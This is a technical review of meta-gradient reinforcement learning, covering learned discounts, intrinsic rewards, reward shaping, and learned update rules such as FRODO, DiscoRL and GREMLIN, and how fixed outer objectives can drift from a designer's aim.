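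The extra computation is small because the two heads share most of the network. Bonnet and colleagues blocked the new head's gradients from reaching the shared layers so that it would not disturb the agent's ordinary learning. The outer critic therefore has to use features that the network learned for other purposes, partly under γ. The learned objective may still have some influence through those features, but as prediction error and no longer as a wrong discount in the formula.

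The outer critic also has to predict long-run returns from the start. These are hard to predict, which is one reason to train at a lower γ. The Discounting Chain experiment avoided this problem by using true values. In Snake, the outer critic had to learn, and the corrected agent still performed better. DiscoRL, a later system that learns its whole update rule, also has a separate value function for its outer objective.

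An easier fix would be to rescale the outer scores. Agents usually judge an action by its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the critic's estimate for that state. The advantage should average zero over the policy's own actions. The leak shifts this average, and subtracting the batch's average from every score in it would bring the average back to zero. Bonnet and colleagues tried this with one run on each problem, and γ still moved as before.

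The two-choice example shows why. With both choices equally likely, centring turns the biased scores of 1 and 0.81 into +0.095 for A and −0.095 for B. The correct scores become −0.45 for A and +0.45 for B. Both pairs average zero, but the biased scores push the policy toward A and the correct scores push it toward B.

### Would telling the critic about γ be enough?

Xu and colleagues gave their critic the current γ as an input so that it could keep up when γ changed. This addresses a different problem from the leak. If the critic uses γ well, it outputs an accurate V^γ, which is what causes the leak.

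The input could help if the designer set it to γ′ whenever the critic was used for the outer objective. But the critic would also need to be trained at γ′. Training only at values of γ between 0.8 and 0.9 doesn't teach the network what to output at 0.99.

*Gamma-Nets* (Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues, 2019) trains a single network on many discounts at every step, with the discount as an input. This needs no extra experience, because the same reward and next state give a training target for any discount. On data from a robot arm, a network trained on 32 discounts at a time had lower errors than predictors specialised in a single discount at three of the four discounts tested, and a slightly higher error at 0.99. Such a network would serve the purpose of a second critic if γ′ were always included among the training discounts and used for the outer return.

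The evidence on the input is mixed. Without it, the γ-tuning agents of Xu and colleagues scored well below the baseline. When Zahavy and colleagues repeated the comparison in their own code, leaving the input out gave 240%, close to the baseline of 243%. Including it gave 280.6% for an agent that tuned γ and λ. In their full agent, though, adding the input lowered the median from 364% to about 307%, so they left it out. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the leak, because the input also affects how well the policy and critic adapt.

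### Other errors in the meta-gradient

The meta-gradient is the algorithm's estimate of how a small change in η would alter the outer score. Because of the leak, this estimate is computed for the wrong score. The estimate can also be inaccurate when the score is right.

The fixed objective can measure results after too few updates. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) studied the automatic tuning of learning rates for ordinary neural networks. Even when the tuning looked 100 or 1,000 updates ahead, it did far worse than a fixed rate chosen by hand. The tuning method had enough time to optimise its short-term target well, so the fault lay in the target. Short look-aheads are nevertheless normal in reinforcement learning. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that most methods for long training runs consider only one or a few updates,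 and *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses one.

*One Step at a Time* (Bonnet, Caron and colleagues, 2021) measured how much noise a longer look-ahead adds, using a larger version of Snake in which the agent tuned γ, λ and two other settings.

| Updates looked ahead | Final return | Noise in the meta-gradient (one update = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None, settings fixed | 67 | – |
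| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| Mix of 1 to 3 | 115 | 1.7 |

Each setting had only three runs, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, a moderate look-ahead gave the best results, and mixing several look-aheads gave the same return as a look-ahead of three updates, with much less noise.

Another error comes from ignoring how η affects the data. A change in η alters the policy, which then collects different experience for later updates. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, note that Xu and colleagues, like most others, leave this effect out. In a simple task where agents chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, the usual estimate moved the learned settings away from their best values. Including the missing term fixed that but made the estimate much noisier. The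 researchers concluded that every method they tried had severe drawbacks.

Noise in the agent's own updates can also bias the estimated slope of the outer score. The score is not a straight-line function of the agent's weights, so averaging its slope over many noisy updates doesn't give the slope at the average update. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proved an upper limit on this bias that shrinks with the square root of the amount of data behind each update. For a related method, *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) proves a limit that falls by a factor of 100, rather than 10, when the amount of data increases a hundredfold.

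Liu and colleagues describe a further bias that appears only when the algorithm looks more than one update ahead, so it did not affect the Atari agents of 2018, which looked only one ahead. The bias arises when the algorithm estimates how one update changes the effect of the next. They tested a correction on eight Atari games, with agents that looked three updates ahead, and report substantially better scores with it than without it. Without the correction, the self-tuning agent could score worse than an ordinary agent with fixed settings.

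Vuorio and colleagues argue that corrections of this type add bias. They measure bias against η's effect on the noisy update that the agent actually makes, whereas Liu and colleagues measure it against η's effect on the update that the agent would make with unlimited data. The first standard seems better for an agent that tunes itself while it learns, because η controls those noisy updates. If so, the gains on Atari need another explanation, which neither paper provides.

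## Learned rewards judged by the designer's reward

The agents described so far could change how they added up their rewards, for example by learning a discount factor that made them more or less patient, but they couldn't change what earned a reward. A learned reward can train an agent to do almost anything, including things its designer never asked for, so the fixed objective has to prevent much more.

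### The optimal reward problem

Designers usually train an agent on the reward that expresses their own aim. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) instead separates the reward that scores the outcome for the designer from the internal reward that drives the agent's learning. The idea comes from evolution, in which reproductive success decides which animals thrive, while hunger and curiosity drive their daily behavior.

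The optimal reward problem is to find the internal reward that leads to the best result by the designer's score. For each candidate reward r_η, draw an environment from the range in which the agent will have to work, let the agent learn there for a whole lifetime using r_η, and record everything that happens as a history h. The designer's function F turns this history into one number. The best setting is

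η* = arg max E[F(h)]

where the maximum is over all candidates η, and the average E is over environments and over the chance events in each lifetime. Here r_η is the inner objective and F the outer one. F does not have to be a discounted return. In the experiments below it counts food eaten at full value, however late, while the agents train with γ = 0.99.

If the candidates include the designer's own reward, the best candidate cannot score lower than that reward does. It can score higher if the agent is limited in some way. For example, in the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now (A) and a reward of 2 after five steps (B), an agent that can only train at γ = 0.8 values B at 0.66 and takes A. An extra reward of 0.35 for choosing B raises its value above 1, so the agent chooses B. The designer doesn't count the extra reward and gets 2 instead of 1. An agent that could train at γ = 1 would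 choose B without the extra reward.

### A bird that cannot see the worm

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) studied such limits in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, using a bird that eats worms on a 3 × 3 grid. Each row is a corridor, and walls separate the corridors except at the left end, where the bird can cross. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise.

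In one version, the bird notices the worm only when standing on it and doesn't remember where it has already looked. It learns a model of the world by counting the results of its actions. If an action in some state has led to a certain result in 3 of 10 attempts, the model gives that result a probability of 0.3. At every step, the bird follows the best plan according to this model.

With the designer's reward, this bird does worse than one that moves at random. After it eats a worm in, say, the top corridor, its model gives some chance of finding another one there, so it keeps going back. But the new worm is in a different corridor and stays there until the bird eats it. Each failed visit lowers the estimated chance but never to zero, and the model may not contain any other place with food.

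The alternative reward has two terms:

r_η = η₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + η₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this state. The recency term is 0 for an action that the bird took one step ago in the same state, 0.9 after ten steps and 0.99 after a hundred. Sorg and colleagues searched for the two weights that led to the most worms and ran the resulting birds for 200,000 steps. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, report the same comparison for lifetimes of 10,000 steps.

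| What drives the bird | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms in 10,000 steps | Steps per worm in the long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | about 116,000 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | 167 |
| Best internal reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 | 13.4 |
| Designer's reward, plus memory | – | – | – | 8.7 |

The bird in the last row keeps track of which corridors it has checked since it last ate, and its figure is close to the best possible. Neighbouring corridor ends are 5 moves apart, the top and bottom ends are 6 apart, and eating takes one step, so a bird that checks the two possible places in the better order needs 8⅔ steps per worm on average.

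The best internal reward gets most of the way there by weighting recency almost seven times as heavily as food, even though the bird's model is as wrong as before. Someone who saw only that reward would guess that the designer wanted a restless bird. The distance between the learned reward and the designer's reward is therefore a poor measure of drift, just as the gap between γ and γ′ was for the Atari agents.

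### How much the internal reward can do

In another version, the bird can see the worm but can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, though it may need to plan up to eight. Sorg and colleagues found the best internal reward for each planning depth. This reward made no difference at depth 0, where the bird moves at random whatever its reward, or at depth 8 and above, where the designer's reward already leads to the best behaviour. At the depths in between, it helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead. They conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward different from its designer's.

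An internal reward can help an agent, but it is easy to make too strong. In a domain that Singh and colleagues built, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The designer counts only eating, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The best of 3,240 candidate rewards gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so thirst carried a penalty of 0.04. Every candidate that beat the best reward based on eating alone also penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Agents with other rewards found drinking so rewarding that they spent far more of their lives free of thirst and ate too little. Counting their meals revealed that they had drifted from the designer's aim.

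In fact a flexible enough reward puts no limit on behaviour at all. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, prove this for agents that plan with a model, however bad the model is. Suppose someone wants the agent to rank its actions by an arbitrary score C. Setting the reward to

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max C(o′, b)

produces exactly that ranking. Here o is what the agent observes, T is the model's probability of observing o′ next, the sum is over all o′, and the maximum is over the next action b. The subtracted term cancels whatever the planner would add for the future. So a good reward can make up for any error in the model, and a bad one can produce any behaviour whatever, which leaves the designer's score as the only thing that separates them.

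The same paper introduced the first method for improving a reward within a single lifetime, instead of trying thousands of candidates. The method estimates how each reward weight affects the designer's return and adjusts the weights to increase it. Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge under certain conditions, typically near a setting that no small change would improve, though it may not be the best overall. Their agents learned only the reward and planned with a model they already had.

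### Learning a reward and a policy together

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended this to agents that also learn their policy. A second neural network produces a learned reward for each state and action. The policy is trained to maximize the task reward plus the learned reward, while the second network is trained to maximize only the task reward.

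Write G_task for the return from the task reward, G_η for the return from the learned reward, and w for the weight on the learned reward. Each round has two updates. The first changes the policy's parameters:

θ′ = θ + α(G_task + wG_η) ∂log π/∂θ

The second changes the learned reward by the same chain rule that moved γ in the Atari agents, with the task return as the outer score. Since η enters the first update only through G_η, its effect on the policy is

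∂θ′/∂η = αw(∂G_η/∂η) ∂log π/∂θ

Suppose the agent jumped in a certain state and then scored points. A higher learned reward for jumping in that state makes jumping there more likely, and jumping led to points, so training raises that reward. If the agent had lost points after jumping, training would lower the reward.

Xu and colleagues criticised this method for using the same experience for the update and the check. Zheng and colleagues multiply each step by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, which corrects for the change of policy but not for luck that affects both the update and the check. Such luck probably does less damage here than it did with γ, which it pushed steadily upwards. A lucky task reward raises the outer score but doesn't change ∂G_η/∂η, so with small steps good and bad luck roughly cancel over many rounds. A single lucky stretch can still leave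 the agent with a misleading reward for a while.

The method also avoids the leak that Bonnet and colleagues later described, because the reward network has its own critic, which predicts the return from the task reward alone.

Zheng and colleagues tested their method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps on each. The agent with the learned reward beat the ordinary agent on all 15, and by more than ten percent on nine. It also beat an agent with a small constant reward for staying alive on every game except Space Invaders and Asterix. The comparison somewhat favors the learned reward, because Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of two settings and plotted the best results, while the ordinary agent kept its default settings. Both kinds of agent also trained on clipped rewards in episodes that ended with the loss of a life, so the return in the outer objective differed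 from the game score in the same ways as in the work of Xu and colleagues.

Their tests on five simulated robots are stronger evidence, because the method used the same settings on all of them. The robots had to learn to move, and received their task reward in a lump every 20 steps. Over ten runs per robot, the learned reward clearly helped on four robots but made the agent worse on the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant. The Ant agent drifted by the designer's own measure, even though its learned reward was trained only on that measure.

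Another test trained the policy on the learned reward alone, so the task reward could affect the policy only by shaping the learned reward. This worked about as well as the mixture on three of the five robots, worse on the one-legged Hopper, and better on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. A reward network can evidently learn enough about the task to replace the original reward in training the policy, at least while the outer objective keeps correcting the network.

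### Judging a reward over a whole lifetime

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) scores learned rewards by lifetime return, the total task reward over all the episodes of an agent's training. This credits a reward for what the agent learns in one episode and uses in the next, which an outer objective that counts one episode at a time cannot do. The policy trains only on the learned reward. Each lifetime starts with a random policy and a newly drawn task, and only the reward network carries over from the previous one. The network takes the agent's whole history as input, so it can reward an action in episode 1 and punish the same action in episode 10.

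One of their tasks shows the difference. A room contains three objects, A, B and C, and reaching one of them gives its reward. At the start of each lifetime, the rewards are drawn uniformly, A's from −1 to 1, B's from −0.5 to 0, and C's from 0 to 0.5. An agent judged one episode at a time should always go to C, which averages 0.25, because A averages 0. An agent judged over its lifetime should try both A and C and then stay with the better one, which averages about 0.40 per episode. Trying A gives up 0.25 on average, and the agent makes up that loss within two further episodes.

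The learned reward produced nearly this behaviour. It encouraged the agent to visit A and C in the first episodes, then favoured whichever was worth more, and discouraged B throughout. Replacing lifetime return with episode return in the outer objective lowered performance on this task and on two of the other three. Both versions used the same task reward and differed only in the period over which the outer objective summed it.

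In another task, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the object that was still the best choice. The agent began to behave more randomly and adapted faster once the swap came. This would count as drift if judged over those few episodes, but it was an improvement over the agent's lifetime.

The finished reward also worked for agents it had never trained with, including agents with left swapped for right and up for down, agents with extra diagonal moves, and agents that used a different learning algorithm. The reward stayed fixed while these agents trained, with no outer objective to correct it. That is convenient when the new tasks resemble the old ones. In a maze task with one hidden goal per lifetime, for example, the learned reward encouraged exploration until the agent found the goal, then stopped encouraging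 it. In a maze with a second, more valuable goal, the same reward would probably discourage the agent from looking for it.

### Protection against a bad hint

In these experiments the algorithm had to find a useful reward by itself. Designers often have hints to offer, such as a small reward for getting closer to the goal, but a badly chosen hint can teach the wrong behaviour. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, claim that an outer objective can protect against this. The designer supplies a primary reward r_p, which defines success, and an auxiliary reward r_aux, which is the hint. The agent trains on a mixture:

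r_η = η₁ + η₂r_p + η₃r_aux

The weights can differ from state to state. The whole problem has two levels:

maximise J(θ*) − cγ over η and γ, where θ* = Alg(r_η, γ)

At the inner level, a learning algorithm Alg trains a policy θ* to completion on the mixed reward with discount γ. At the outer level, J scores this policy by the primary reward alone. The term −cγ, with c a positive constant, slightly favours low values of γ. A policy can do well at a low γ only if the mixed reward quickly shows which actions are good, so the penalty favours informative rewards. Without this penalty, the method might ignore every hint.

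In one grid task, the agent gets a primary reward of 100 for reaching the goal and an auxiliary reward of 50 for entering the centre, which lies on the way. The designer means the 50 as encouragement. If the two rewards are simply added, however, the agent can do better by circling back into the centre repeatedly than by reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, entering the centre every second step is worth 50/(1 − 0.99²), or about 2,500, if the episode goes on long enough. Passing through once and reaching the goal is worth at most 150. Agents trained on the plain sum learned to circle.

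The outer level scores a circling agent at 0 because it never reaches the goal. Lowering η₃, the learned weight on the bonus, would let the agent reach the goal more often, so the outer gradient lowers it. A weight of 0 would remove the bonus, but in the experiment η₃ became negative, which penalised the agent for entering the centre.

To find this gradient, Gupta and colleagues use the fact that a fully trained policy no longer changes. If Δ(θ, η) is the inner update, then Δ(θ*, η) = 0. This must remain true when η changes a little, and so

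dθ*/dη = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂Δ/∂η

Xu and colleagues looked at the effect of η on one update. This formula gives the effect of η on the final result of training, without retracing the steps in between.

### Potential-based shaping

There is an older way to add hints safely, and it needs no outer objective. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that a designer can assign each state a potential Φ(s), meaning a guess at how promising it is, and change the reward to

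r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are optimal. When the discounted rewards are added up, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. If the potential is 0 at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. No action can affect that, so the ranking of policies stays as it was.

With Φ = 50 at the centre of the grid and 0 elsewhere, an agent gains 49.5 on entering the centre and loses 50 on leaving one step later, which is also 49.5 after discounting. The agent therefore gains nothing by circling, however often it does so. This is true for any potential, even a badly chosen one.

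The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. It concerns the best possible policy, which a limited agent may never learn. Singh and colleagues point out that the bird that couldn't see the worm needed a lasting change in behaviour, but the influence of shaping fades as the agent learns. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for the simple policy-gradient method in their experiments, shaping does not change the average update and can make individual updates noisier.

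### Tests with good and bad hints

Gupta and colleagues compared their method with the plain sum of the two rewards and with shaping. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the best score is 500. One hint gave +5 for each action that matched a good controller's and −1 for any other, and the harmful version reversed the signs. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and scores 1 if it reaches the top. One hint rewarded rocking in the right direction, and the other rewarded speed, which is only loosely related to success.

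| Method | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, harmful hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level method | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Plain sum | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Shaping | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two-level method came close to the best score in every column. In CartPole, it scored about 2 percent lower than the plain sum with a good hint, and it prevented an almost complete failure with a harmful hint.

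The strange results for shaping in CartPole come from using it outside its guarantee, which requires a potential that depends only on the state. These hints also depend on the action, but Gupta and colleagues used them as Φ anyway because there is no standard way to handle this case. After the terms cancel, only the negative of the current action's hint remains. With the good hint, good actions therefore lose 5 and bad ones gain 1. The harmful hint is reversed too, so it helps the agent. The speed hint in MountainCar does depend only on the state, so the guarantee holds there. The shaped agent still scored 0, as expected if shaping leaves the average update unchanged and the agent hardly ever reaches the top by chance.

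### What the protection depends on

The formula for dθ*/dη assumes that inner training has finished, but in the experiments the policy got only 15 updates between changes to the reward. Suppose one part of the policy closes 10 percent of its remaining gap with each update and another part closes 1 percent. After 15 updates they have covered 79 and 14 percent of the way, but the formula treats both as complete. It can then overrate changes to the reward that act mainly through the slow part. Starting each round of training from the previous policy and changing the reward only gradually reduce this error. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that the error is bounded if the policy always comes close enough to its end point. Their good scores suggest that the policy came close enough in these small tasks, but a large network may stay much further away.

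The outer level also needs some success to learn from, as it did on Atari. If no episode reaches the goal, a harmful weight doesn't change. The agents collected data with the plain sum of the rewards for their first 30 to 150 episodes, so a hint that kept them from ever reaching the goal in that time could have disabled the protection.

The preference for low discounts also means that the outer objective is not quite the designer's reward. In MountainCar, the constant c was 0.25 and the highest score was 1. Under the formula, a policy trained at γ = 0 that reached the hilltop 76 percent of the time would outrank one trained at γ = 0.99 that always reached it.

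The method protects only what the designer has labelled as primary. In HalfCheetah, the standard reward combines a reward for moving forward with a small penalty for the force applied at the joints. Gupta and colleagues made forward movement the primary reward and the penalty the auxiliary one. When they multiplied the penalty by four, agents trained on the plain sum made no progress, while agents trained with their method still learned to run. That is the intended result if the designer cares only about running, but if the designer also wants to spare the joints, nothing in the outer objective makes the algorithm keep the penalty.

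## Agents that learn the whole update rule

Agents with a learned reward still use hand-written formulas to turn rewards into updates. In the systems below, a neural network replaces most of those formulas, and the designer controls little beyond the outer objective and the choice of games.

### FRODO: a network that outputs the training target

The Atari agents of 2018 could adjust one or two numbers in their return. In 2020, Xu and colleagues replaced the whole return with the output of a neural network:

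G = g_η(τ)

Here τ is a stretch of experience and η is the set of all the network's weights. The network's inputs include the rewards, the discount and the critic's estimates for later states, and training has to find a useful way to combine them. The method is called FRODO, for Flexible Reinforcement Objective Discovered Online. After the agent makes five updates with the learned target, the algorithm adjusts η the way the earlier agents adjusted γ, with an ordinary return as the outer objective.

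One test used Catch, a game in which a pellet falls down a grid and the agent slides a paddle along the bottom row to catch it. A catch earns 1 and a miss earns −1. Each inner update used only three steps of experience, while the outer objective used the complete return. Early in an episode, three steps contain no reward, so the agent can learn from those moves only if the update target includes a prediction of what happens later. Over ten runs, FRODO exceeded the best score possible for an agent that looks only three steps ahead, and eventually caught every pellet. Its network had learned some form of bootstrapping without being programmed to.

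The other small test was a prediction task with no decisions. A walker moves at random along five states. Leaving on the right earns 1, and the reward for leaving on the left switches between 0 and −1 every 960 steps. Without discounting, the correct prediction for the middle state therefore switches between 0.5 and 0. Each adjustment of η used six stretches of 16 steps (five for updates and one for the check), so η could be adjusted only ten times between switches. FRODO's predictions were still more accurate on average than those of a standard critic at any of six settings of λ, and its errors rose less after each switch.

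The Atari experiments compared FRODO with *IMPALA*, which also supplied the outer objective. Each of the 57 games ran for 16 billion frames, or more than eight years of play at normal speed. FRODO's median score was below IMPALA's at first but eventually exceeded it by a clear margin.

This result depended on a restriction. Xu and colleagues added a term to the outer loss that penalises targets that disagree with each other from one step to the next:

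c × (r + γG_next − G)²

Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.9 and the target for the next state is 2. A consistent target for the present state is then 1.8, and with c = 0.1 a target of 3 incurs a penalty of 0.1 × 1.2², or 0.144. The best version used this penalty to restore some of the hand-written formula. On eight games, removing the penalty lowered the scores and made training less stable, and raising c to 1 also lowered the scores.

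The term also puts the learned target inside the outer objective, so the network can reduce this part of the loss by making its targets agree with one another, whether or not those targets improve play.

On Atari, the outer return also relied on the agent's critic, which the inner updates had trained towards the learned target. Bonnet and colleagues later described the same leak, but there was more room for error here because a critic trained on a learned target could in principle predict anything. The outer loss limits this error with the consistency term and a term that penalises the critic's errors against the ordinary return. The Catch experiments avoided the problem because they used complete returns, which need no critic.

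### One rule for many agents

FRODO learns a target for one agent in one game. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) instead trained a single rule across many agents, each of which started from scratch in its own environment. At every step, this rule, called the Learned Policy Gradient, receives the reward, the discount, the probability of the chosen action, a marker for the end of an episode, and the agent's predictions for the present and next states. It outputs how strongly to raise or lower the action's probability, and what the agent should have predicted. It doesn't receive the screen image or the list of actions, so the same rule can train agents in very different games.

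The agent's prediction, a list of 30 numbers, replaces the critic. The numbers have no predefined meaning, and training gives them whatever use raises the agents' returns. They therefore can't be checked against the rewards that followed, as a critic's estimate can.

### DiscoRL

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev et al., *Nature*, 2025) presents DiscoRL, which applies this idea on a much larger scale. The project page, *disco rl*, summarises the paper. The outer training, called discovery, works as follows.

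1. A large population of agents plays a varied set of games, one game per agent. Each agent outputs a policy and several predictions, some of which have no preset meaning.
2. A single neural network, the meta-network, defines the loss for every agent. It takes the agent's rewards and predictions and produces targets for the policy and the predictions, and the agent's update moves its outputs towards those targets. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first updates are random too.
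3. The algorithm estimates how well the updated agents perform and works out how a change to the meta-network would have improved that performance.
4. It adjusts the meta-network and repeats.

The outer objective in step 3 is the ordinary return that agents earn in their games. DiscoRL estimates it with a separate value function, like the outer critic of Bonnet and colleagues, because nothing ensures that the learned predictions measure reward. The meta-network can therefore change nearly everything about how an agent learns without changing the formula that scores the result.

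The Disco57 rule was learned from the 57 Atari games and scored on those same games. *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article, gives its score as 13.86, higher than those of earlier hand-designed rules. The score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is human level, so it isn't comparable with the medians reported for earlier agents.

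The tests on other games are more informative about the rule itself. Oh and colleagues used Disco57 to train new agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added these two sets to the discovery games to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which had not been used to discover either rule. They report that DiscoRL beat or came close to the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that rules improved with more, and more varied, discovery games. DiscoRL also worked for agents with far more parameters and data than those used in discovery.

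### Why drift is hard to see from inside

A designer who finds that γ has fallen to 0.8 can work out which delayed rewards the agent will now ignore, but can't do the same with a list of numbers that have no definition. Distance from a conventional objective is also as poor a guide here as it was for learned rewards. Xu and colleagues compared FRODO's learned target with the ordinary return on eight games. The gap changed during training, followed a different pattern in each game, and stayed small only in Pong. Yet FRODO eventually outperformed the agent that trained on the ordinary return.

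Researchers can test what the learned predictions mean after training. For Learned Policy Gradient, Oh and colleagues trained a small network to recover the true value of a state from the 30 numbers the agent predicts. It was almost as accurate as a conventional critic at the original discount of 0.995, and it also recovered values at lower discounts, which a single value estimate can't supply. In DiscoRL, the predictions carried information about large upcoming rewards and how random the policy would soon be. These tests cover only the information the researchers thought to look for and the games they tried. Conventional critics have also been proven to converge to the right values in small problems. Learned Policy Gradient has no such guarantee, and its predictions could in principle cycle or diverge, although in 128 grid worlds they settled on nearly the same values from two random starting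 points.

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, call rules of this kind "almost completely uninterpretable". They also had a language model propose rules as readable code. When the learned part was one component of a standard algorithm, the code did worse than neural networks on the training tasks but best on new ones. The language model's proposals failed badly when there were many unfamiliar inputs, and the approach needs a good existing algorithm to start from. For a rule like DiscoRL's, the practical way to detect drift is to train agents with it and measure what they do.

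### What a frozen rule does on new tasks

When discovery ends, the designer freezes the meta-network's weights. As with a finished learned reward, no outer objective then corrects the rule if it trains new agents badly. Hand-written algorithms also have no outer objective to correct them. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) hid the end-of-episode signal from agents trained with A2C, a standard algorithm, and their score fell from 0.996 to 0.0007 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But people can find and repair this fault because they know what the signal does in A2C's formulas.

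The designer wants to discover a rule that trains good agents on future tasks. The outer objective measures returns on the chosen games, so the choice of games is part of the proxy, even if every reward in them is correct. Learned Policy Gradient, a rule learned from 15 toy environments, trained Atari agents to above human level on 14 games, but it generally trailed A2C, and on Yars' Revenge its agents settled early on a poor policy. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that more training levels led to better results on unseen games, and that concentrating on levels where a hand-written algorithm beat the learned rule by the widest margin improved results further.

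Gaspard (2026) made an extreme choice of games in *GREMLIN*, running DiscoRL's procedure on 16 games made from random neural networks. Half of the reward in each game came from matching a random strategy and half from a random score for the next state. Gaspard then froze the learned rule and trained new agents with it. These agents closed 96 percent of the gap between random play and DQN, another standard algorithm, on four new random games, but did less well on six games designed by people. The table gives average scores for five agents per game, and higher is better.

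| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat the untrained rule it started from on all 26 games in the study, but DQN beat GREMLIN on 25 of them. These comparisons use average scores, and some individual agents did much worse. On Space Invaders, three GREMLIN agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule. GREMLIN had only one discovery run, with a small fraction of DiscoRL's experience, so a longer run might do better.

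Disco103 can perform poorly even on games used to discover it. In the Disco103 column, the rule barely improved on random weights in Breakout, which was one of those games. Gaspard's agents used small networks that received the console's memory instead of images, and they trained for 4 million steps, compared with 200 million in the published evaluation. In Pong, another discovery game, all 30 of Luo's runs stayed near the lowest possible score. The first layer of the agent's network had stopped responding to test images, which suggests a problem with the setup. During discovery, such a failure would at least have appeared as a low outer score.

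The objective can still change when Disco103's weights are frozen, because Disco103 has a memory that carries over from one update to the next and affects the targets it produces. Luo tested the memory's effect by multiplying every reward in Catch by a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged. With the memory intact, agents scored at least 0.8 at every scale from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, they reached 0.8 only at scales of 1 and above. Luo also trained new agents at the smallest scale, starting them with a memory from agents trained at the largest. They scored 0.53 when the memory could keep changing, but only 0.02 when Luo restored its old contents after every update. So the memory can correct some mismatches without any outer objective.

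Luo also reversed the paddle's controls halfway through training. DQN did slightly better than Disco103 when their stores of past experience were the same size. With a larger store, DQN seemed to recover much worse than Disco103, but it was still learning from experience collected before the change.

The discovery games had no other learners. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) put Disco103 into teams whose members learn at the same time. As a direct replacement for MAPPO, a hand-written algorithm for teams, it scored lower in all 24 paired comparisons on three simple tasks. In a navigation task, the Disco103 agent's team improved by 1.07 points during a short training run. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained policy, it scored 0.12 points lower than before training. The team's improvement had come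 from the partner's learning and from the two agents adjusting to each other.

They also examined Disco103's learned predictions, and report that these became almost uniform in teams, with an entropy of 8.485 nats, and so carried little specific information. But the entropy of a distribution over the 600 categories they describe cannot exceed 6.40 nats, so the figure is hard to interpret. Removing the training signal for these predictions made the policy less random, so the predictions still affected learning.

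With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO in return on the navigation task, 1.83 to 1.74. But all members of its teams reached their goals in 68 percent of episodes, compared with 95 percent for MAPPO. Luo and Li attribute the lower rate to compromises in which teammates moved closer to their goals without all reaching them.

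## How a fixed proxy stops tracking the designer's aim

A separate critic, fresh data and a longer look-ahead help an algorithm raise the outer score more reliably, but they don't help if that score is wrong. A score that is right when the designer writes it can also go wrong later, because the agent meets something the designer never considered or gets very good at raising the score.

### A reward written without lava in mind

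*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects lawns and dirt paths and writes a reward that works well on both. The robot then operates on ground that also has lava. Alice's reward contains no penalty for lava, so the route with the highest reward may run through it.

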